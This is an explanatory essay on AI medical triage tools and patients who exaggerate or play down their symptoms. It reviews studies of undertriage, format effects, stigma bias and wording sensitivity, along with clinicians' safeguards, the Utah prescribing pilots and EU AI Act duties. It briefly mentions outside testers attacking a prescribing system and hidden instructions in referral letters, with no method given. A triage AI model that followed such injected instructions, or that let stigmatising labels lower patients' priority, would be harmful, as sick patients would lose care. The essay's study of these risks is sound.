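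Another safeguard, a ChatGPT Health banner linking to a suicide crisis line, seems unreliable, and reassuring test results had no consistent effect on it. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal ones, although normal blood tests do not make a suicidal person safe. In another scenario, it appeared more often with test results (16 responses) than without them (seven). Seven such scenarios were tested in two versions each, and the banner never appeared for ten of the 14 resulting vignettes.

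### The dispute over the format

In March 2026, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney replied that the exam-style prompt caused much of the failure. The tool had to answer with a single letter, using only the information in the message and without waiting for answers to any questions. People usually consult a chatbot without these restrictions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, first tested five general-purpose models on 17 scenarios of their own. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the exam format and 70.1% when the models received patient-style messages and answered freely. The difference was much larger in an asthma case, although the clinical details were the same in both formats. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash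 in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in every run when they could answer in prose. Two Claude models recommended it in every run in both formats.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation corrected the models' triage. They withdrew that general claim in a revision, after running the plain version of each of the 60 original vignettes through six models and varying the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

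| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Free-text answers did worse this time. Every one that counted as undertriage had been scored as C, usually because the model told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if things got worse or a test was abnormal. Two of the six models being tested scored the answers, and they had to reduce that advice to one letter. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most of them safe and disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient clearly belonged at level D.

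The replication makes it hard to treat 52% as a general failure rate for AI triage. It does not rule out that rate for ChatGPT Health, which the Sydney researchers could not test because it was unavailable in Australia. In their correspondence with the journal, Ramaswamy and colleagues had defended single-letter answers as a way to score consistently, while accepting that the format could suppress more qualified advice. They also argued that real users would probably get worse results, because their messages are less complete and organised than a vignette. The small drop in accuracy for free-text answers to patient-style messages gives this argument some support, although part of the drop came from the scoring.

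About 60% of the free-text answers made the level of care depend on something the model did not know, such as a blood glucose reading. An honest patient can check and reply, but one determined to avoid hospital can skip the test or falsely report a normal result.

In a related paper from May, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the format effect inside three smaller open models. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. While the model was processing the case, the classifiers scored 0.95 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the format made no significant difference. Just before the model chose an answer letter, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.87, and the internal activity mostly reflected the answer instructions.

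The scores also fell just before free-text answers, so this loss of information cannot by itself explain the format effect. But the researchers found other signs that the effect arises when the model selects an answer. Shuffling which letter stood for which level raised the smallest model's accuracy from 55% to 70%, about the same as in free text. In the two larger models, free-text answers were less accurate than letter answers, though for one of them the difference could be due to chance.

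### Testing the minimising result again

The replication of the 60 vignettes and the main experiments in the May paper used the versions without a minimising comment, so they cannot confirm or refute its effect. The best evidence comes from a small side experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues on two of the original emergency vignettes, the asthma attack and the diabetic ketoacidosis, both without test results. They gave two models all 16 variations of each.

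| Model | Vignette | Emergency care advised, no comment | Emergency care advised, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Asthma | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Diabetic ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Asthma | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Diabetic ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Comments from family or friends had no effect on GPT-5.2, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's emergency recommendations from 13 of 16 to 3 of 16. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The result is also more serious than the original one, because these were clear emergencies, where the comments had not seemed to affect ChatGPT Health.

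Two vignettes are far too few to rank the models, and newer models have since replaced both. The experiment shows that one model's resistance to a relative who plays down the symptoms does not guarantee that another model will resist, and that an average over many mild or borderline cases can hide a severe failure in a particular emergency. Mount Sinai has announced that the original team will test updated versions of ChatGPT Health and other consumer tools. Those tests would be more useful if they included more emergencies and played down the danger to different degrees, from a relative's opinion to a missing symptom.

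### One discrediting detail

A patient can also lose priority because of what someone else has written about them. Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested this using real records from two US emergency departments, at Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. They published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026 as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*.

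UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a press release from the university where Jarrett works, describes how researchers paired patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival and asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. Because the researchers knew what had happened to the patients, they could check the answers against real outcomes rather than a nurse's opinion. With neutral records, all three models picked the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance.

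The researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who later got worse. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that they made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. These were the main results:

| Added detail | Effect on the patient who later got worse |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Lost priority in up to 9.4% of comparisons |
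| History of psychiatric emergencies | Lost priority in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Stigmatising instead of neutral wording | Harmful changes rose by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points |
| Race, language or insurance status | No consistent harmful change |

The frequent-visit label did harm in every model and at both hospitals. The 9.4% and 9.5% are the worst results, not averages, and Alexander notes that the effects varied a lot by model. The label always went to the patient who would deteriorate. In a real waiting room, the less ill patient would sometimes have it, and lowering that patient's priority would happen to be correct. The percentages therefore measure how easily a label can displace someone who needs care, not how many more mistakes a hospital would make overall.

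Some of the paired phrases differ in more than tone. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient has a higher risk of an overdose or a serious infection. If a model gives that patient less priority, it has treated a reason for concern as a reason to doubt the patient, which is more than a reaction to a rude phrase. The neutral alternative to "17 visits in the past 12 months" was "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", which adds chronic illnesses and omits the number of visits.

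The lack of a consistent effect of race is encouraging but not conclusive. In the ChatGPT Health test, undertriage in the clear urgent cases was slightly more common for Black patients, at 19 of 112 responses against 16 of 112. The odds ratio was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a large one. Models that learn from nurses' past decisions may also pick up human disparities that these experiments would not reveal, because they changed only a word or two. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* cites a finding from the Californian hospitals that Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be undertriaged.

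### The way patients describe themselves

The way patients express themselves can affect a model's advice even when nobody tries to discredit them. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote clinical cases to change or remove the patient's gender, make the description more emotional or colloquial, or add hedging and anxiety. Five models and ten physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed an in-person visit, and needed a test or referral. The questions came from a 2025 study by the same first author.

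GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% versus 90.5%). When the wording became more emotional, its accuracy fell by ten percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points with every kind of rewriting, including gender changes. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate on the original cases but never lost more than four points.

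Rewriting a description might accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases in which the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the researchers had selected cases in which the physicians' decisions were stable.

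The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. Some patients might therefore get more care by using dramatic wording, without inventing a symptom. This would be risky because some models also made more harmful errors under some rewrites. Such sensitivity to wording is also unfair to patients who are simply anxious or expressive and cannot know how a particular model will respond. All five models are now old, so their individual scores matter less than the finding that high accuracy on tidy descriptions did not predict stable recommendations when the wording changed.

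### When the first complaint is too mild

A patient who plays down symptoms may mislead a model most in the opening sentence. Srirag and colleagues found that six models relied heavily on the first four utterances of a triage conversation, and examined why later evidence had so little effect. The models could find the later evidence. When the researchers removed the opening exchange and asked two models to list red flags in the rest, the models agreed on 3.8 per conversation for the most urgent simulated patients and 1.8 for the least urgent.

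The models had difficulty using the information they had found. For the four open models, the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the correct urgency level as the conversation went on. This should have risen with more evidence, but the typical probability fell to between about a sixth and a half of its starting value. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not solve the problem, and it reduced agreement with the correct level in four of the six models.

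Models seem to give the chief complaint unusual weight wherever it appears, rather than simply favouring whatever comes first. When the researchers moved the opening exchange to the end, performance returned to normal once the model received it. Either way, if a man describes a heart attack as heartburn and later admits that his arm aches and he is sweating, a model may list both symptoms as red flags but still rate him as a patient with heartburn. This is an inference, because the researchers did not test minimised complaints, but it would be easy to check by rewriting the first few lines of their conversations.

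### Teaching software to doubt

Making AI triage more suspicious, an obvious response to gaming, could push some patients further down the queue. The models in Jarrett's experiment already moved patients with psychiatric histories and frequent visits down when researchers had asked only who was at greater risk. A developer could make a model more suspicious by instructing it to watch for exaggeration or by training it on cases that staff considered dubious. Staff may already find these same patients hard to believe, so training a model on staff suspicions could lower their priority further.

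Suppose 1,000 honest patients need urgent care, and 200 of them have one of these labels. A credibility check wrongly flags 10% of the unlabelled patients and 30% of the labelled ones as unreliable, and the software lowers the urgency of everyone flagged. It undertriages 80 unlabelled patients and 60 labelled ones, so labelled patients are 20% of the total but 43% of those undertriaged. The developer might report only the overall false alarm rate of 14%, which would hide the 30% rate among labelled patients.

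The error can also reinforce itself. A patient whom the software wrongly ranks low may leave before seeing a doctor and come back the next day. The extra visit on the record then makes the patient look even more like someone who comes too often. If staff record the earlier visit as unnecessary, a model trained on those records will learn to repeat the low ranking.

Frequent visitors may be more likely than other patients to feign symptoms, since some have much to gain from a bed or a meal. Ignoring visit history could therefore discard useful information. But frequent visits can also be a sign of severe chronic illness, and someone who exaggerated last month can have a heart attack today. Removing the label may not remove its influence, because a list of psychiatric medicines could reveal much the same information.

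Researchers could use Jarrett's method to measure the danger before a hospital uses such a system. They could take the records of patients who are known to have deteriorated, add or remove the discrediting detail, and run each version with and without an instruction to look for exaggeration. If the instruction lowers priority more for records with the detail than for those without it, then screening for patients who game triage disproportionately harms sick people whom staff already tend to disbelieve.

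## Safeguards clinicians use and what they could do for AI triage

Nurses and doctors had to act on accounts they could not verify long before triage software existed, and they usually looked for information that did not depend on the patient's word. Most of their methods work without anyone judging whether the patient is honest, which makes them better models for AI triage than a credibility score.

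### Measurements and quick tests

An abnormal vital sign is evidence of illness whatever the patient says. A man who insists he is only tired, but whose systolic blood pressure is 80, will move up the queue, so measurements are a good way to catch patients who understate their symptoms. They are less useful for catching exaggerated or invented symptoms. A normal oxygen level casts some doubt on a claim of severe breathlessness, but no instrument measures pain, and a patient who reports collapsing an hour ago may have recovered completely.

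Measurements also miss many seriously ill patients who are honest. The Danish emergency department that triaged almost entirely on vital signs gave high priority to fewer than half of the patients who soon needed intensive care. A quick test can partly make up for this, as rapid electrocardiograms did for the undertriaged heart attack patients in California.

Software that people use at home usually has no instruments. One AI system in Utah renews existing prescriptions. Unlike a pharmacist, it cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug (Drug Topics, 2026). The software could ask the patient to type in a reading, but it would have to take that reading on trust, like the patient's other statements.

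### Open questions before leading ones

Starting with an open question such as "Tell me what happened" makes patients supply the details unprompted, whereas "Does the pain spread to your left arm?" reveals which answer matters. The open question therefore catches people who want a high priority but don't know which symptoms would get it. It also gives honest patients who are anxious or eager to help less opportunity to agree with a suggested symptom.

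An open question will not catch anyone who has looked up the right symptoms, and it works badly for people who describe illness poorly. The woman who could say only that she was "just off" also needs specific questions. Triage staff can start with an open question, then ask everyone the same red-flag questions, and treat a symptom that a patient reports only when asked as seriously as one the patient volunteered.

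No published trial seems to have tested whether this order reduces false answers at triage. Indirect evidence suggests that a prompt can distort answers, since the Turkish self-triage application classed patients as urgent when they accepted its default pain score. Language models relied heavily on the opening complaint in Srirag and colleagues' experiment, so they may handle open questions worse than nurses do.

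### Watching the patient

Observation is most useful when it concerns a specific fact, such as whether a patient can walk or finish a sentence. The Cape Town staff, for example, saw patients leave their wheelchairs after triage. A general impression that someone is faking symptoms is much less reliable, and research on feigned symptoms suggests it is sometimes no better than chance.

Even specific facts can mislead. Pain comes and goes, and some patients with a heart attack sit quietly. Observation should be better at revealing danger in a patient who plays down their symptoms, because sweating, grey skin and laboured breathing are hard to hide.

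One nurse told Valasaki and colleagues that she cannot see a patient's face or body language during telephone triage, so she has to work out from the words what the patient is trying to say. A chatbot usually has even less information because it cannot hear the patient's voice. Developers could add a camera or microphone, but they would need to show that the software does not mistake a stoical manner, a disability or an unfamiliar accent for a sign that the patient is well or lying.

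### Records and second informants

Medical records can contradict a false claim about the past and supply facts that the patient leaves out. A medicines list, for example, might reveal a blood thinner that makes a minor head injury dangerous. Records cannot show whether a new pain is real, and they contain other people's mistakes and prejudices. Triage software must also be able to read them. *Patient facing online triage tools and clinician decision-making*, a 2025 systematic review by Paule, Abel and colleagues, found no study of how well online triage tools work with general practices' electronic records.

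A relative, carer or ambulance crew can describe a seizure that the patient does not remember or a fall that the patient is hiding. However, a second informant may share the patient's motive to mislead staff. The patient may also give a false account because the informant is present, for example by explaining away an injury that the informant caused. Staff who ask for a second account therefore also need to speak to the patient alone.

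NIHR ARC West's *Online consultations guidance for clinicians and practice managers*, written for general practices in England, recommends letting people submit requests for family members and letting administrative staff fill in the form with patients over the telephone. It warns of the risk to confidentiality. These measures are meant to help people who struggle with online forms, and there is little direct evidence on whether a second person's account makes triage more accurate.

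### Assessing patients again while they wait

A second assessment can correct a wrong urgency level, whatever caused the error. It gives a patient who played down their symptoms at the crowded front desk another chance to describe them, and it reveals deterioration that nobody could have predicted. It may also show that a patient who claimed to be unable to stand is now walking.

Staff have to be able to find the patient first. One doctor told Pather and colleagues about having to fetch a woman with an ectopic pregnancy from outside an emergency centre that had run out of space. In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. The doctor also described a patient with appendicitis waiting outside on a drip.

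If a nurse takes five minutes to reassess each of 24 waiting patients, one round takes two hours. This may be why the second triage that the South African guidelines recommend almost never happens. Software could send each patient a few questions every half-hour at almost no cost, but patients who are tired of waiting have an obvious reason to report feeling worse. Readings from a wearable monitor would be harder for patients to manipulate, though the monitor would miss most of what vital signs miss. To get better evidence, hospitals would need to compare departments that reassess patients on schedule with similar ones that do not.

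### A second decision by a nurse

England has unusually good data on secondary triage. Callers to the NHS 111 advice line first speak to an operator with no clinical training, who follows a computer program. About half of the calls then go to a clinician for secondary triage. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues) compared the operator's urgency level with the nurse's in 98,946 calls from April 2019 to October 2020.

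Nurses lowered the urgency of 74% of the calls, raised it for 12% and left it unchanged for 15% (figures are rounded). They lowered the urgency of 92% of the calls that operators had marked for care within an hour, and judged that 17% of that group needed only self-care or had no urgent need. They also raised 9% of the calls marked for care within 24 hours to an emergency or to care within two hours.

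A caller who exaggerated to get into the one-hour group would therefore probably not have stayed there, assuming nurses treated that caller like the others. The caller would still have spoken to a nurse, which may have been the aim. The many reductions are weak evidence of lying, because a cautious program used by untrained operators would produce the same pattern.

Chest pain was the complaint that nurses were most likely to move up to a higher urgency, even though people often use it to jump queues. Operators send calls they consider emergencies straight to an ambulance or emergency department, so the nurses heard only from callers whose chest pain had sounded less alarming. Some of these callers may have described it too mildly.

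The level a caller received depended heavily on which nurse took the call. Across the middle 95% of nurses, the odds of choosing care within six hours varied 55-fold. If an average nurse would rate a call as urgent half the time, a nurse at the low end of that range would do so 12% of the time and one at the high end 88%. A dissatisfied caller could ring again and hope for a different nurse.

Sexton and colleagues had no data on what happened to the patients, so they could not tell which changes were correct. The nurses also used different software from the operators, which may explain some of the disagreement. The study shows that a clinician's review often changes the result, but not that it makes triage more accurate.

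### When the clinician sees only a form

Many general practices now have a clinician review what a patient types. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that online requests to English practices roughly tripled in two years, to 8.3 million a month by October 2025. A clinician reading these requests cannot hear the patient's breathing, notice a hesitation or ask what the patient meant.

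Paule and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of such forms from the UK, Sweden and Spain. In several, clinicians found decisions harder without these cues, or could not work out the patient's main concern. Some patients chose a form for one condition and then described something else in the free-text box. In six studies, clinicians hesitated to make decisions without phoning the patient or arranging an appointment.

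Four studies reported that patients had learned to game the forms, so that clinicians gave them urgent appointments they did not need. Three reported that patients played down symptoms, some of them to avoid calling the emergency services, which could delay treatment or a referral. A form that turns away anyone who reports a red-flag symptom therefore gives people who want to see their own GP a reason to hide it. A safer design would warn the patient and still pass the answer to the practice.

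Forms gave clinicians more time to read and plan than they have during a conversation, and some patients were more willing to write about embarrassing problems than to discuss them in person. In four studies, photographs of skin problems sent with forms also helped clinicians decide. But a photograph is little help with chest pain, and it may be old or show someone else.

These counts don't measure how often patients lied. None of the 14 studies examined clinicians' decisions directly, and Paule and colleagues rated as low quality one of the studies that reported both gaming and playing down. Half of the studies concerned one product, eConsult. Its maker funds half of the lead researcher's doctorate but had no part in the analysis.

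Evidence on the software is just as thin. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for studies of AI triage with real patients in primary care and found only four that met their criteria, all of rule-based tools. None measured harm to patients directly. In the Finnish study, a symptom checker undertriaged 17% of 877 patients relative to a nurse's assessment. Researchers examined 21 critical cases individually and found none in which it had compromised safety. This is reassuring about those cases but doesn't show whether the tool is safe when patients give false answers.

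### The cost of disbelief

People with sickle cell disease often face suspicion when they ask for help. In this inherited condition, misshapen red blood cells block small vessels and cause attacks of severe pain. No test can confirm that a patient is in pain, and vital signs may be normal. Patients who have had many attacks often know which opioid works for them and at what dose, and staff may take this knowledge as a sign of drug seeking.

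*The impact of race and disease on sickle cell patient wait times in the emergency department* (Haywood et al., 2013) used national survey data from the United States. Patients with sickle cell disease waited 25% longer than patients in general, but this gap disappeared after adjustment for race. They also waited 50% longer than patients with a broken long bone, even after adjustment for race and triage level. Disbelief could explain this second gap, since both groups arrive in severe pain but a fracture is visible on an X-ray. It is only one possible explanation, because the data do not show what the staff were thinking.

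In 2014, an expert panel of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute recommended starting pain relief within 30 minutes of triage, or within an hour of registration. A fixed target leaves less room for a nurse's doubts to delay treatment.

Disbelieving prisoners who say they are ill can be fatal, even though they have a motive to feign illness because a hospital is more pleasant than a cell. In August 2014, police in Western Australia locked up a 22-year-old Aboriginal woman, known publicly as Ms Dhu, over unpaid fines. She complained of severe pain, and officers took her to hospital twice, but doctors declared her fit to return to custody. Some officers believed she was faking. She died on a third trip, from an infection that had spread from around a broken rib to her lungs and blood. The coroner described the police's conduct as unprofessional and inhumane, and criticised her medical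 care.

Ms Dhu's death illustrates how an early judgement can discredit everything a patient says afterwards, though a single case cannot show how often this happens. Once doctors had cleared her, the officers' suspicion appeared to have medical support.

Milder forms of disbelief are harder to trace. A patient with obesity told Valasaki and colleagues that they had been asking for months to see a specialist about bladder problems, but the GP kept changing the subject. The researchers usually did not know how such cases ended. They recommend that clinicians explain why they do or do not consider a symptom worth investigating, so that stigma influences the decision less.

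### The cost of belief

Accepting false claims also harms people, since every patient who jumps the queue makes others wait. To compare the two costs, let *p* be the probability that a report of chest pain is false, and *r* the share of true reports that turn out to be heart attacks. Let *F* be the cost of treating a false report as urgent and *M* the cost of making a patient with a heart attack wait. Believing the patient is better when

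(1 − p) × r × M > p × F

In the Southampton ambulance calls, about one in 18 patients with chest pain had a heart attack or a related emergency. With that figure for *r*, a nurse who thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient is lying should still believe the patient if *M* is more than 18 times *F*. If she is 90% sure that the patient is lying, *M* must be more than 162 times *F*.

Suppose a false claim takes 15 minutes of a doctor's time and makes 20 people wait that much longer, or five hours in total. Multiplied by 162, that is about 34 days of waiting. Suppose also that when a heart attack patient isn't believed, the delay in treatment kills one in 100, who would otherwise have lived another 20 years. That is an average loss of 73 days of life per patient. Even if an hour in a waiting room were as bad as an hour of lost life, it would be better to believe the patient until the nurse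 was about 95% sure they were lying.

These values are invented, and *F* could be much higher in a very crowded department. Each successful lie may also encourage more lies. But the calculation compares only believing the patient with disbelieving them, and staff can often check the claim instead. An electrocardiogram takes a few minutes and is useful whether or not the patient is honest.

Staff may underestimate the harm of disbelieving patients because they see less of it. Everyone in the room is annoyed when a patient gets out of a wheelchair after triage, but a patient wrongly sent home may die elsewhere, and the nurse may never find out.

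### Four rules for AI triage

These considerations suggest four rules. No published trial appears to have tested any of them in AI triage with patients known to be lying.

| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Normal readings alone never cancel a red flag | Existing triage scales use it, and the Danish comparison supports it |
| Doubt triggers a check, not a lower level | Untested as a rule; rapid electrocardiograms in California are the closest example |
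| Staff audit a sample of decisions | Utah is trying it for acne prescriptions, with no published results yet |
| A false answer can win little | Theory and an experiment with imaginary illnesses support it; Utah is trying it for acne |

The rule on normal readings is justified because a normal reading is only weak evidence against serious illness. In a hypothetical example, an electrocardiogram is abnormal in 60% of patients with a heart attack and in 10% of other patients with chest pain. If one patient in 18 has a heart attack, a normal result lowers the probability to about one in 39, which is still too high for a doctor to send the patient home on that evidence alone. The rule also lets people who falsely report chest pain keep their place in the queue until a clinician has examined them. Software should accept this drawback because it cannot distinguish these people from patients in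 the early stages of a heart attack.

Under the rule on doubt, software that detects a contradiction would leave the urgency level unchanged and call for a specific check, such as a pulse reading, another question or a call from a nurse. A clinician could lower the level after the check, but the software could not do so by itself.

The request to the nurse is also better worded as a task, such as "repeat blood pressure and ask about medicines", than as an opinion, such as "possible exaggeration". The opinion may stay in the record and count against the patient at the next visit, with both staff and software. Hospitals can go further and base checks on symptoms. If everyone with chest pain gets an electrocardiogram, staff do not have to decide whom to suspect.

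Without penalties, however, checks alone do not stop patients from gaining by lying. The other two rules are therefore to look for patterns of false answers and to reduce what patients can gain from them.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in which software prescribes acne treatment to adults in Utah without an office visit. The software acts on what patients report, and the pilot's design limits the damage a false report can do. The pilot is not triage, since patients aren't competing for a place in a queue.

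Patients in the Utah program verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. It can prescribe creams and other treatments for the skin, but not tablets, and it does not treat severe acne.

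Somebody who exaggerates their acne can therefore get little more than a cream they hardly need, and the face scan checks its severity without relying on what they say. Minimising is riskier. Doctors generally avoid prescribing retinoids, a common type of acne cream, during pregnancy. If the approved treatments include one, a patient who hides a pregnancy could receive it, because the scan would not detect the pregnancy.

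Physicians review the prescriptions in three stages, according to the company's account quoted by ABC News. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The software then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software escalated. ASCO AI in Oncology gives a stricter schedule for the later stages, with daily reviews and then weekly samples.

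Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These are sensible tests of whether the software makes reasonable decisions from the information it has, but weaker tests of safety. If treatment seriously harmed 0.6% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such harm among 500 people.

High agreement is even weaker evidence that patients are answering truthfully. A physician who reads the same false answers as the software may well make the same decision, and their agreement will count as a success in the review. To detect false answers, reviewers need information the software did not have, for example from a phone call to the patient or a later examination.

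The size of an audit's sample also matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month rest on false answers. A random 10% sample would include at least one 88% of the time, and two on average. This might be enough to alert the company to a new trick, but it would leave about 18 cases unexamined. In triage, an audit should also sample patients with low urgency levels, because one that covered only urgent cases would miss patients who were rated low because they minimised their symptoms.

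Doctronic's system for renewing prescriptions in Utah shows why ordinary safety data can miss patients who game the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months, during which a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. However, outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", which may be true, but people who lie to get a drug are not typical users. In their case, the more relevant protections are the checks on identity and existing prescriptions, and the block on dispensing controlled drugs.

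The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from its software's outputs. The agreement runs for 12 months and is not an endorsement by the state.

### Making a false answer worth less in triage

Triage cannot fully copy the acne pilot, because urgent patients need the same fast access to a doctor that dishonest patients want. But hospitals can change what patients get for a particular answer. A report of chest pain could lead immediately to an electrocardiogram and a nurse's examination, and the wait for a doctor would then depend on the findings and the patient's history. This would not delay care in a real emergency, and it would reduce what someone could gain by reporting chest pain just to see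 a doctor.

Hospitals can also give people fewer reasons to lie. One rural hospital in the Western Cape has a primary care nurse who usually works four-hour shifts on Saturdays and Sundays, when the emergency centre gets busy. Patients with minor problems can then get what they came for without claiming to be urgent. Another hospital gives patients rated green a letter and sends them to a clinic. This saves the doctors' time, but if patients expect the clinic to turn them away, it gives them even more reason to avoid a green rating.

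Openness about the rules has a similar drawback. Some of the hospitals in Pather and colleagues' study use posters or other publicity to explain how triage works, and one doctor said this had helped quite a lot. Honest patients probably wait more willingly when they know why others go first. Hospitals can explain the colours and waiting times without publishing the answers that lead to orange.

### What EU law requires

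The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A form for booking routine GP appointments is probably not covered by these entries, although it may count as high-risk on other grounds, such as being a medical device.

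Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the systems' life, use suitable data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not mention patients who lie, so whether it covers them depends on how courts and regulators interpret two of its paragraphs.

One paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. This requirement arguably covers a patient whose answers contradict each other. It is harder to apply to a consistent lie, because a system that gives high priority to reported chest pain is working as intended.

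The other paragraph deals with attacks by "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to cause a mistake. It could cover hidden instructions in a referral letter. On the most natural reading, it does not cover everyday exaggeration or fabrication, because an ordinary patient is an authorised user and a false statement about pain exploits no technical flaw.

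Article 9, on risk management, fits better because it requires companies to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines to include misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. Doctors already report that patients invent symptoms to be seen sooner, so a company would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. It would have to assess the risk and take suitable measures, but it would not have to detect every lie.

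None of these duties applies to triage systems yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and moved the start date for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Some triage software will fall into both groups, and its makers would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. If the software is a medical device, the EU's medical device rules already require its maker to consider foreseeable misuse.
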